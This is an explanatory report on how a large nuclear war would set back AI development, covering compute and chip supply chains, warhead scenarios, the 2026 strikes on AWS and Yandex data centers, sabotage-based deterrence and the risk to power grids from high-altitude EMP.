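# AI development after a nuclear war between major powers

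## What AI development needs and where it is located

A nuclear war between major powers would interrupt much of the world's industry, and with it the development of artificial intelligence (AI). AI progress might stop for a few years in some places, or for decades, and the countries that resumed it might not be the ones that lead today. Almost nobody has written about this directly. Studies of nuclear war deal mainly with deaths, climate and food, while studies of AI hardware mostly assume a working world economy, so an answer has to combine the two, starting with what AI development uses and where those things are.

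An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Computers set the weights by processing enormous amounts of text and other data (training), then use them to respond to requests (running the model, or inference). Both training and inference depend on specialized chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. The total calculating capacity of these chips is called AI compute.

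### Three levels of resumption

"Resuming AI work" can mean running existing models, training new ones, or training a model better than any that existed before the war. The third is a return to the frontier, where a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. A claim that AI would survive a nuclear war, or that the war would set it back by decades, is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three it refers to.

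Running an existing model requires a copy of the weights, some chips, electricity, and someone who can keep the machines going. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and copies are already on computers in many countries. Such models can do difficult technical work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, without human help, for about $1,000 each. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. Forty chips would therefore need about 80 kilowatts, which one large diesel generator can supply.

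Training a new model takes thousands of chips wired together on a single calculation, with steady power for weeks or months. It also takes data, training software and engineers who can keep the run from failing. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, and reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 of the later A100s. An A100 does about a third of the work of its successor, the H100, so GPT-4's cluster was equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. A country could train a useful model with fewer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its training data was carefully selected and cleaned.

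For a return to the frontier, the richest companies in the world have set the bar, and they set it in peacetime. Some arithmetic gives a sense of how high it is. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, give xAI's Colossus machine a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second from 200,000 chips of the H100 class, or 10¹⁵ per chip. If chips reach 40% of their peak in real training, which is a typical sort of figure, the run comes to

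5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 14 million chip-days.

Training Grok 4 would take about ten weeks with 200,000 chips. A country with 10,000 working chips would need about four years, assuming that none broke and all of them were used for training. The leading models at the time of a war would also need more compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, matching the leading models would take five times as much compute for each year that passes before a war.

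The calculation probably overstates the difficulty in one respect, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and survivors could continue to do so. But finding these methods requires experiments, which also need chips. The final training run is only part of what a frontier laboratory uses its compute for.

### What the work consumes

Chips come first among the inputs, but they are useless without a data center, a building with cooling, fast internal networks and a heavy-duty power connection. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in peacetime the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus, which serves the AI company Anthropic and is no longer the largest, holds the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs.

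AI development needs a large and steady supply of electricity. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state uses at its peak. According to Epoch AI, single sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, which is enough for a mid-sized city. A government with a damaged grid would have to choose between powering a data center that large and powering a city. The choice would be much easier for the smallest sites, which is one reason to expect that some old models would be run long before any large training took place.

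AI development needs researchers who can devise new methods and a larger number of engineers who can keep chips, networks and cooling systems working. The United States has more of these researchers than any other country. Skilled people are harder to count than power capacity.

Code and weights also preserve what earlier researchers learned, but weights are more widely available than training code. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 without their training code and only four with open-source training code. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release. Survivors outside the leading companies would therefore have many finished models but little of the code used to train them. Lacking that code would make training models considerably harder but would have little effect on running them.

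AI development also needs a lot of money. Epoch AI finds that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that the whole industry's annual capital spending will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Only about twenty countries have a yearly output that large. After a war, spending on that scale would use labor, metals and electricity that people also needed for food, heating and repairs. It seems very unlikely that any surviving government would give AI the share that investors give it now.

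### From a design to a working chip

A company such as Nvidia or Google first designs the chip in software, which takes a year or longer. Engineers design it for one manufacturing process, so a different fab (chip factory) cannot use the files without changes. The fab works on discs of extremely pure silicon, usually 300 millimeters across. It coats a disc with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away material where the pattern leaves gaps. It then adds the next layer and repeats the process, through hundreds of steps in total. A speck of dust during these steps can ruin a chip. The finest patterns require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that do this.

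SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, also packages them, mounting the processor and memory side by side on a thin connecting layer. The four largest American designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's supply of both this packaging and this memory in 2025, by value, according to Epoch AI. Other industries would therefore have no large stock to divert after a disaster. Finished chips go into servers and the servers into data centers, and it may take three to six months after a chip is sold before it does useful work.

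The AI supply chain can grow only as fast as its slowest part. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judges that chip production has become the limiting factor for AI compute, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build even when customers will pay very high prices. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the whole supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and think it would be difficult for any one country to cover them all.

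A company's headquarters and its physical work can be in different countries. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. A headquarters brings profit and influence in normal times, but after a nuclear war, with trade and payments broken, the facilities within a country's own territory would presumably matter much more.

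### Where the compute is

Analysts measure the combined capacity of different AI chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI converts chips to this unit by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The comparison uses specifications on paper and leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which affect real performance.

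Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. Growth has since slowed a little. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run models as agents, which work through long tasks independently, had risen 4.6-fold. If the 2.6-fold rate held through 2026, the world would end the year with about 42 to 52 million H100-equivalents. Liang (2026) points to a similar total. It reported in August that some 60 giant data centers amounted to about 12 million H100-equivalents and 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies a world total of roughly 44 million, though the estimate is imprecise because the count included sites still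 under construction.

Most of this hardware is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an October 2026 analysis of customs records, which found that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same analysis, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of those are weaker models. The Chinese figure is less certain than the American one because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

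About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. Estimates for individual countries are much vaguer. In May 2025 Epoch AI described Germany, Japan and France as marginal, and listed plans for sites of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India, some due only around 2030. An 18% share of the late-2026 stock would be around eight million H100-equivalents. The whole world had fewer than seven million at the end of 2024, if the stock tripled in 2025 as Epoch AI estimates. So even a war that destroyed every AI chip in both the United States and China could leave the other countries with about as much compute as the whole world had two years earlier.

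That offers limited reassurance, because many of the remaining chips are in US-allied countries that might be hit in a large war. The chips are also scattered among owners and sites that have not been connected for a single training run. They would be far more useful for running models than for training new frontier models.

Within the leading countries, the chips are also concentrated at relatively few sites. About a hundred sites may hold close to half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that 86 sites held 44% of it. By 3 December, its list had grown and its estimate was 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are American.

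If the stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 60% of the chips in place at the end of the year are less than a year old. At its present rate of output, an undamaged chip industry could replace the world's current stock in less than two years, and large data centers take about as long to build. If war destroyed the industry, AI developers would have only the surviving chips until it was rebuilt.

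### Why the size and aims of the war matter

A nuclear war could involve anything from a few weapons used on military bases to thousands used on cities. Strategists distinguish counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's nuclear and other military forces, such as missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports, from countervalue attacks, which target cities and industry. In practice the two overlap, because ports, airfields and headquarters are often in or near cities, and a planner may count power stations and chip factories as part of the enemy's military strength.

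The difference is still large for AI. A counterforce attack on thinly populated areas could leave most data centers standing and most of their engineers alive, but the data centers might not have power. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of electric and magnetic fields that can damage grids and electronics over a wide area without directly harming people. An attacker might use one at the start of either kind of war.

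A countervalue attack would destroy the AI inputs in the cities it hit. It would also set those cities on fire, and the soot could reach the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the whole planet, an effect known as nuclear winter. Researchers measure such scenarios in teragrams (Tg) of soot, where one teragram is a million tonnes. The amount of soot depends on how much burns, which depends on how many weapons are used and what they strike. Even a country that no weapon hit could have to use all its electricity, fuel and skilled people to feed itself, although its chips were intact.

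The effect of a nuclear war on AI development would depend on where the warheads landed as well as how many were used. A few dozen weapons around Taiwan could end most of the world's production of AI chips but leave every American data center running, and the United States could then train and run models for as long as its existing chips lasted. A far larger exchange confined to missile fields on two continents might leave the chip factories undamaged, and recovery would then depend on how soon engineers restored power and whether shipping continued.

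## A 2,000-warhead exchange between the United States and Russia

The US Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review how nuclear war would affect the environment and society. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), offers four scenarios as common starting points for other researchers. In the largest, the United States and Russia explode 2,000 warheads. A war between the United States and China involves 400, and one between India and Pakistan involves 150. In the smallest, a country explodes a single warhead to demonstrate its resolve.

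The committee worked from public estimates of each country's arsenal and assumed that about half would be used, because some weapons would be under maintenance or in reserve and the war might stop before either side had used the rest. The US-Russian scenario starts with 500 shorter-range weapons in a regional war, followed by 1,500 long-range ones, about half of what the New START treaty allowed the two countries to deploy. The committee gave the scenarios no probabilities, and cautioned that the real number of warheads could be more than double or less than half the number it assumed.

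A weapon's yield is the energy it releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs each yielded roughly 20 kilotons, or 20,000 tonnes of TNT. The weapons in the US-Russian scenario are 5 to 50 times as powerful. The distances below come from the same study and apply to explosions in the air.

| Yield | Warheads in or near cities | Warheads elsewhere | Radius of heavy blast damage | Radius of fires |
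|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 280 | 670 | 1.3 km | 4.1 km |
| 500 kilotons | 120 | 540 | 2.2 km | 7.9 km |
| 1 megaton | 0 | 390 | 2.8 km | 10.2 km |

The committee assumed that planners would aim mainly at military targets and that most of these are outside cities, which it defines as places with more than 100,000 people. Only a fifth of the warheads therefore explode in or near a city, and none of those has the largest yield used in the scenario. The total yield is about 815 megatons. The scenario in a 1985 study for the National Academies included 25,100 warheads and up to 8,500 megatons, so descriptions of nuclear war from that time don't fit today's arsenals well. In the US-China scenario, 180 of the 400 warheads explode in or near a city, which is a larger share.

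The National Academies committee's scenarios are essentially counts of warheads. The committee did not model any of these wars or estimate what each would destroy, and it left out radioactive fallout, explosions above the atmosphere, and a war involving the United States, Russia and China together. Any conclusion about data centers has to combine the warhead counts with what physicists know about the effects of a single weapon.

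### What one warhead does

When a warhead explodes in the lower atmosphere, about 35% of its energy leaves as heat, half goes into a shock wave, and the remaining 15% is radiation. The flash of heat lasts about three seconds for a 100-kiloton weapon and nine for a one-megaton weapon, and it can set fire to paper, fabric and wood several kilometers away. The shock wave follows, and where it suddenly raises the air pressure by 140 kilopascals, an increase somewhat larger than normal atmospheric pressure, it heavily damages buildings. The shock can blow out some of the fires, but it also breaks gas pipes and electrical equipment. Investigators estimated that such damage started more than half of the fires in Hiroshima.

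A shock wave weakens as it spreads, because its energy has to fill a larger and larger volume of air. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the distance at which the pressure drops to a given level grows with the cube root of the yield. For 140 kilopascals the National Academies figures give

radius = 0.28 km × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3),

which is 1.3 km for 100 kilotons and 2.6 km for 800. Eight times the yield doubles the radius and quadruples the area. Eight separate 100-kiloton warheads would therefore wreck twice the area that one 800-kiloton warhead would, which makes total megatons a poor guide to the damage in a war.

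Heat from a nuclear explosion spreads over the surface of a sphere, so in perfectly clear air its reach would grow with the square root of the yield. Real air absorbs and scatters some of the heat. Between 100 kilotons and a megaton, the radius of fires grows about 2.5-fold, compared with 2.2-fold for blast.

When a nuclear fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil and debris, which mix with radioactive material from the bomb and fall on the land downwind, mostly within a day. A weapon that explodes high enough produces little of this fallout. Planners use low explosions against hard targets such as missile silos, and 1,080 of the 2,000 warheads in the scenario explode at low altitude or on the surface. A war of this kind would therefore cause heavy fallout, particularly downwind of missile fields.

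Fallout radiation fades quickly at first. By a common rule of thumb, it drops to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of its strength at one hour. Chips tolerate much larger doses than people do. A data center in the path of the fallout would probably have working hardware that nobody could safely go near for days or weeks.

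### How much ground 2,000 warheads would cover

Suppose that each warhead destroys everything within 5 km and that none of the circles overlap. The total area is

2,000 × π × (5 km)² ≈ 157,000 square km.

The United States has about 9.15 million square km of land, so the circles would cover 1.7% of it even if every warhead from both countries landed there. In practice, a large share would land on Russia.

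The scenario's mix of weapons provides a check on the 5 km radius. Adding up the areas for all 2,000 warheads, as if each exploded in the air, gives about 25,000 square km of heavy blast damage and 305,000 square km with enough heat to start fires. The average warhead would then have a radius of about 2 km for heavy blast and 7 km for fire. The 5 km figure falls between these and seems about right for a data center. Most data centers are wide, fairly light buildings with cooling units and transformers outside, and they would presumably stop working at pressures well below those that wreck sturdier buildings. Fire damage is harder to predict, since some sites have a lot of open ground around them.

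Several of these assumptions make the area too large. *Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that planners often assign more than one weapon to an important target in case the first fails. Many of the circles would therefore overlap. An explosion at the surface also delivers only half to three quarters as much heat as one in the air, and buildings shield some areas from that heat. In a three-dimensional model of a 10-kiloton explosion in San Francisco, strong heat reached a much smaller area than the flat-ground formula implies.

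Fires and fallout would spread beyond the 5 km circles. A chapter from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory argues that analysts have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that nobody can yet assess all of them together. But even if the affected area were three times as large as the circles suggest, about 95% of US land would be outside it.

A data center's survival would therefore depend on its distance from the aim points. If 750 warheads fell on the United States, the 5 km circles would cover 0.6% of the land, and a hundred data centers scattered at random would probably lose one or none. Actual accidental losses would be higher because some data centers are near cities, ports and power stations that interest military planners.

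About a hundred sites may hold close to half of the world's AI compute. Most of them would survive if planners did not target them, but 2,000 warheads are more than enough to target every site, and few would survive that.

### What each side would aim at

Russia's plans matter most for American data centers, but very little about them is public. American plans are better known and give some idea of how planners think. In 1991, congressional auditors described four groups of targets in American plans: nuclear forces, leadership and its communications, other military forces, and war-supporting industry. The last group includes arms factories, oil refineries and "basic economic and power production facilities." Kristensen and colleagues believe this description is still largely accurate.

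In 1974 the Pentagon told its planners to do moderate damage to about 70% of each enemy's war-supporting economy. Planners now look more for key points whose loss would stop the rest of a system from working, which helps explain how the United States could cut its deployed warheads so far. The 2024 guidance commits the country to counterforce and says that it does not rely on a countervalue approach. This could still allow strikes on power stations and refineries, which count as military targets in the 1991 categories.

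Soviet planners similarly meant to hit missile sites, weapon stores, command systems, military industry and political centers, some of them in major cities. For Russia today, Kristensen and colleagues draw on a 2021 briefing by the strategy expert Kristin Ven Bruusgaard. It lists possible targets that include communication and command sites, the infrastructure and economic assets that keep a state running, and cities. Bruusgaard concluded that Russian nuclear operations aim to eliminate threats rather than destroy societies. Russia has treated all US allies as legitimate targets since 1993, and many of the AI chips outside the United States and China are in allied countries.

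Data centers are not on any of these lists, but a planner could easily classify them as communications or economic infrastructure, especially if the armed forces used them. American planners also consider how easily an enemy could rebuild a target. A data center full of chips from Taiwan would be slow to replace, which might make it a more attractive target to an attacker who expected a long war.

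### Two versions of the war

In a counterforce attack, many of the warheads would hit missile fields in thinly populated areas. Many of the newest AI campuses are also far from cities, because companies wanted cheap land and power. Older data centers tend to be closer to people. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British charity that studies war and pollution, describes data centers as often in populated areas. Some would be close enough to a targeted headquarters, port or airfield to burn, but most American AI chips would probably survive.

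Owners of surviving data centers might not be able to use them. Many sites would lose grid power, some would lie under fallout, and the government would need diesel for other purposes. A site with its own generators and fuel could resume running existing models within days. Training new models would have to wait until someone could spare tens or hundreds of megawatts for months. If that happened within a few years, the United States might well be the first to return to the frontier of AI development, since it would still have more AI chips than all other countries combined. This depends on Russia striking only military targets and on the grid being restored, and the second condition may be harder to meet.

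An attack that also targeted cities and industry would leave much less intact. Even in the National Academies scenario, which is mainly counterforce, the 400 warheads that strike in or near cities could start fires over about 38,000 square km, 24 times the area of Greater London. An attacker targeting cities would use more warheads on them. Data centers in and around the cities would burn too.

Remote data center campuses might survive, but one that draws a gigawatt needs a power station or major substation nearby. A planner targeting power production could destroy those facilities without considering AI. Surviving sites would have trouble getting fuel and spare parts, and many of their engineers would be dead, since most live in cities. If soot from the fires caused a nuclear winter, food could become the main concern everywhere.

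Some Americans could probably still run open-weight models after such an attack, because a few dozen chips and a generator are enough. Large training runs in the United States would stop until people had rebuilt much of the grid and its suppliers, which would probably take many years. AI development would therefore be more likely to return to the frontier in another country.

### The attacks on data centers in 2026

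Until recently, whether an attacker would target data centers was mostly guesswork. An early sign came in 2022, when Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centers were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles. According to CEOBS, a conservative count of attacks on data centers had reached 27 by 17 October 2026, and more have followed. The attacks on Amazon and Yandex are the best documented.

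In early March 2026, in the first days of the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires did more damage. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. If such support is enough to make a company a target, any AI developer that works for the armed forces would be one too.

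AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers kept separate so that one group can fail while the others keep working. In Bahrain the damage affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). On 15 September, about six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Recovery in the other two UAE zones was still incomplete. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

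AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but did not say when it would finish. By then the UAE was considering underground data centers (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google. They struck Sasovo on the 8th, Kaluga on the 9th and a site near Vladimir on the 11th. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely, and Kaluga lost part of its equipment.

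After the first drone strike on a Yandex data center, connectivity on the company's network fell to about 70% of normal (Antoniuk, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, 2026). The third strike disrupted more than 80 of its cloud services (The Moscow Times, *Дроны атаковали третий дата-центр «Яндекса» за неделю*, 2026). Russians could not order taxis, make payments or check their email, and banks, shops and news sites that stored their data with Yandex also went down.

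Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one of its six large data centers and moving the work to the others. When three were damaged within four days, its cloud service went into emergency mode, which one analyst took to mean that it had no spare capacity left. Yandex advised its customers to arrange backup with competitors.

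Replacing the destroyed equipment could take up to six months, according to industry sources in Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). But a month after the attacks, engineers had restored 97.16% of customers' cloud data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). They had given up on the remaining 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. By early December, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files on its Disk storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

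Yandex has three supercomputers built from Nvidia A100 chips. Shortly after the strikes, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* said they were in the data centers that Ukraine had hit and predicted a further setback for Russian AI, because Russia could not easily replace the chips. Yandex later announced that all three machines were undamaged. According to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says Three Supercomputers Survived Data Center Attacks* (2026), it had moved them to safer sites and planned to use them again for training language models. If so, AI chips can survive an attack that closes their building, and their owners can move them afterward. Survivors of a nuclear war might also be able to move chips from sites on the edge of a blast zone, or from intact sites with no power.

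These attacks show that two governments at war thought data centers worth attacking, for somewhat different reasons, but they do not prove that nuclear planners have added data centers to their target lists. A nuclear war would also involve drones, ordinary missiles and sabotage, so a data center could be lost without a nuclear strike. Large sites are hard to protect from any of these. They cannot move, and the Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran has threatened, was first planned to cover ten square miles (about 26 square km), roughly a third of the area of a circle with a 5 km radius.

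### Why repairs would take longer after a nuclear war

Amazon and Yandex made their repairs in conditions that nobody would have after a large nuclear war. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on new infrastructure, and its customers could move to undamaged regions. Yandex still had half of its large data centers and could rent capacity from Russian competitors. Both companies could still order equipment from factories abroad. Even so, The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Russian buyers expected server and cloud prices to rise after the October strikes, partly because computing capacity was already short.

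A 2,000-warhead war would disrupt the competitors, the grid and the repair crews at the same time. The National Academies committee expects that a breakdown in one sector, such as energy, could disable water, food, health and communications in unpredictable ways. Six months is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate for recovering from comparable damage to a data center, and even that depends on manufacturers still making servers.

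Two things make the comparison less bleak. Amazon's slow progress may have been due as much to the threat of more drones as to the repairs themselves, since a company has little reason to rebuild quickly where it may be attacked again. Commercial operators also try to restore everything for every customer. A government that needed a few hundred working chips could collect them from several damaged sites, ignore the lost data, and run an existing model long before anyone had repaired a whole data center. This would help much less with large training runs.

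### If the war were about AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states could deter each other from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang wrote the paper and named this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

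The argument is that a state with a decisive lead in AI could overpower its rivals, or lose control of its system and endanger everyone, so rivals must stop any state from gaining such a lead. They would begin with spying and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on the data centers' power supply or cooling, and then attack the data centers physically. Each state would expect this response and would therefore hold back.

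Deterrence of this kind needs a threshold that both sides can observe. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a training run that is about to produce a dangerous lead may look like any other from outside. A government that misjudged its rival's progress could strike without good cause or wait too long. Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly, since a company can copy model weights to another site, and Yandex was apparently able to move whole supercomputers. The threat of physical attack is more believable after 2026, however, because drones kept Amazon's sites in Bahrain out of service for more than six months.

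Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also advise governments to build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack on them would spare the population. Distance would protect a data center from warheads meant for a city, but it would also make a deliberate attack on the data center easier to order, because fewer civilians would die.

If the conflict turned nuclear, AI facilities would be among the main targets on both sides, whereas planners in a war over territory might leave them alone. An attacker who wanted to end a rival's AI program for good would have reason to hit laboratories, power supplies and chip factories as well as data centers, and would have to expect the same in return. Such a war could involve far fewer than 2,000 warheads and kill far fewer people than a large counterforce exchange, yet do more damage to AI development. Most of the remaining AI chips would then be in countries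 that had stayed out of the war.

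## High-altitude nuclear bursts and the loss of electric power

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere could cut off electricity across a large region, including to data centers that no warhead hit. Experts disagree about how much equipment it would ruin, and so about whether the outage would last days or years. Direct evidence is scarce and comes mostly from two tests in 1962.

### Starfish Prime and the test over Kazakhstan

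On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific in a test named Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, about 1,445 km away, the electromagnetic pulse knocked out some 300 streetlights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone company's microwave link, according to Fandom's *Starfish Prime*. Power lines had picked up the pulse like antennas. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* reports that 36 strings of lights failed. The rest of Hawaii's electricity supply kept working.

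The explosion did more damage to satellites. It released huge numbers of fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet, and satellites were irradiated each time they crossed it. The American Physical Society reports damage to at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Seven failed, including Telstar, the first civilian communications satellite, according to heise's *How the USA destroyed its Telstar 1 satellite in a nuclear test*. The timer on Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, failed and its solar panels were damaged, according to The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime*.

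In October 1962 the Soviet Union exploded a weapon of about 300 kilotons high above Kazakhstan. Emanuelson's *Soviet Test 184* points out that the region below was populated, heavily industrialized and electrified. The pulse therefore reached far more equipment than Starfish Prime's had. In the 1990s, Russian scientists reported that it had blown fuses along a 570 km telephone line, shut down a buried power cable about 1,000 km long and started a fire at a power station in Karaganda.

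Neither test is a good guide to what would happen now, because grids in 1962 relied on electromechanical switches, which withstand surges far better than microchips do. The tests do show that the pulse can damage equipment over great distances and that it enters mainly through long wires. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere and in space, so researchers have since relied on laboratory pulses, computer models and solar storms.

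### What the pulse consists of

Engineers divide the pulse into three parts, E1, E2 and E3, in order of arrival. *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (Humphreys, 2022), a report for the US Congress, describes how E1 forms. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules about 30 km above the ground. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off an intense burst of radio waves.

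E1 can reach 50,000 volts per meter within a few billionths of a second and ends in less than a millionth of a second, too quickly to heat heavy machinery. But cables carry the surge into small electronics, such as power station controllers and the digital relays that disconnect a line when there is a fault. One explosion can expose about three million square miles, close to the area of the contiguous United States, although the field is much weaker than its peak across most of that area.

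E2 resembles lightning and is about 500 times weaker than E1. Ordinary lightning protection would probably be enough, unless E1 had already damaged it.

E3 lasts for minutes. The fireball and its debris distort the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives a current through long power lines. The size of the current is roughly

current = field × length of line ÷ resistance.

A line 200 km long in a field of 25 volts per km would have 5,000 volts across it. If the circuit, including the return path through the ground, had a resistance of 5 ohms, 1,000 amperes would flow.

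Large transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another, are especially sensitive to the E3 current. They run on alternating current, which completes 50 or 60 cycles a second. The E3 current flows in one direction for many seconds and magnetizes the iron core until it is fully magnetized for part of each cycle. Magnetic fields then leak into the surrounding metal and heat it. The transformer also draws a large amount of reactive power, which a grid needs to maintain its voltage.

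Voltage can collapse before a transformer overheats. The collapse causes a blackout, but it may also save transformers, because disconnected lines no longer carry the current.

### How a failure spreads

Power stations must always produce as much electricity as customers are using. If many customers are disconnected at once, generators speed up, and their safety systems disconnect them from the grid. Other generators then have too much or too little load and disconnect in turn. A solar storm set off such a cascade in Quebec in March 1989. Seven devices that supported the voltage shut down, the whole grid failed within 90 seconds, and six million people lost power. Nine hours later, a million still had no power.

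An EMP would start many such failures at once. One explosion could expose thousands of substations within a single cycle of the current, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Protection of High Voltage Power Substation Control Electronics from HEMP and IEMI*. The United States has three large grids, in the east, the west and Texas, connected only by links that keep a disturbance in one from spreading to the others, but an attacker with several weapons could strike all three.

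### The EMP Commission's case for a long blackout

The most influential pessimistic assessment is *Critical National Infrastructures*, published in 2008 by the EMP Commission, a group of experts set up by Congress. The commission exposed four industrial control systems to simulated pulses and injected surges into the cables of other equipment. All four systems malfunctioned at times. Some needed only a restart, and others needed new parts. Desktop computers and remote control terminals were the most fragile, while old electromechanical relays survived every test.

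The commission thought a sudden loss of 1% of demand could bring down a grid and a loss above 10% very probably would. It expected an EMP to cause a loss above 10%, so it judged the collapse of the affected grid "virtually certain." It estimated that restoring even reduced service could take many weeks, possibly months, and perhaps more than a year in some places.

Transformers were the main reason for the longest estimates. The United States had about 2,000 of the largest, and the world's factories made fewer than 100 a year. The commission also worried that damage could grow faster than crews could repair it if their supplies ran out before the grid was working. Crews need fuel, batteries, spare parts, food and telephones, and these run out or fail in a long blackout.

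The tests were weak evidence for some of these conclusions. The commission usually tested one or two samples of a device, from one or two manufacturers. No computer model at the time could predict what many simultaneous failures would do to a grid, so the commission relied on expert judgment to estimate restoration times. Those estimates may be right, but they are much less certain than the commission's language suggests.

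### EPRI's case for a shorter one

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members generate and deliver about 90% of American electricity, reached a milder conclusion after three years of tests and modeling. EPRI (2019) found that E1 and E3 together could black out a region but not the whole country, and that damage to large transformers would be minimal. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts if utilities had installed protection against E1, such as shielded cables and surge filters.

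In 2022, Humphreys found that no federal rule required such protection and that private investment in it had been patchy. EPRI's result therefore applies to a better-protected grid than the United States had at the time.

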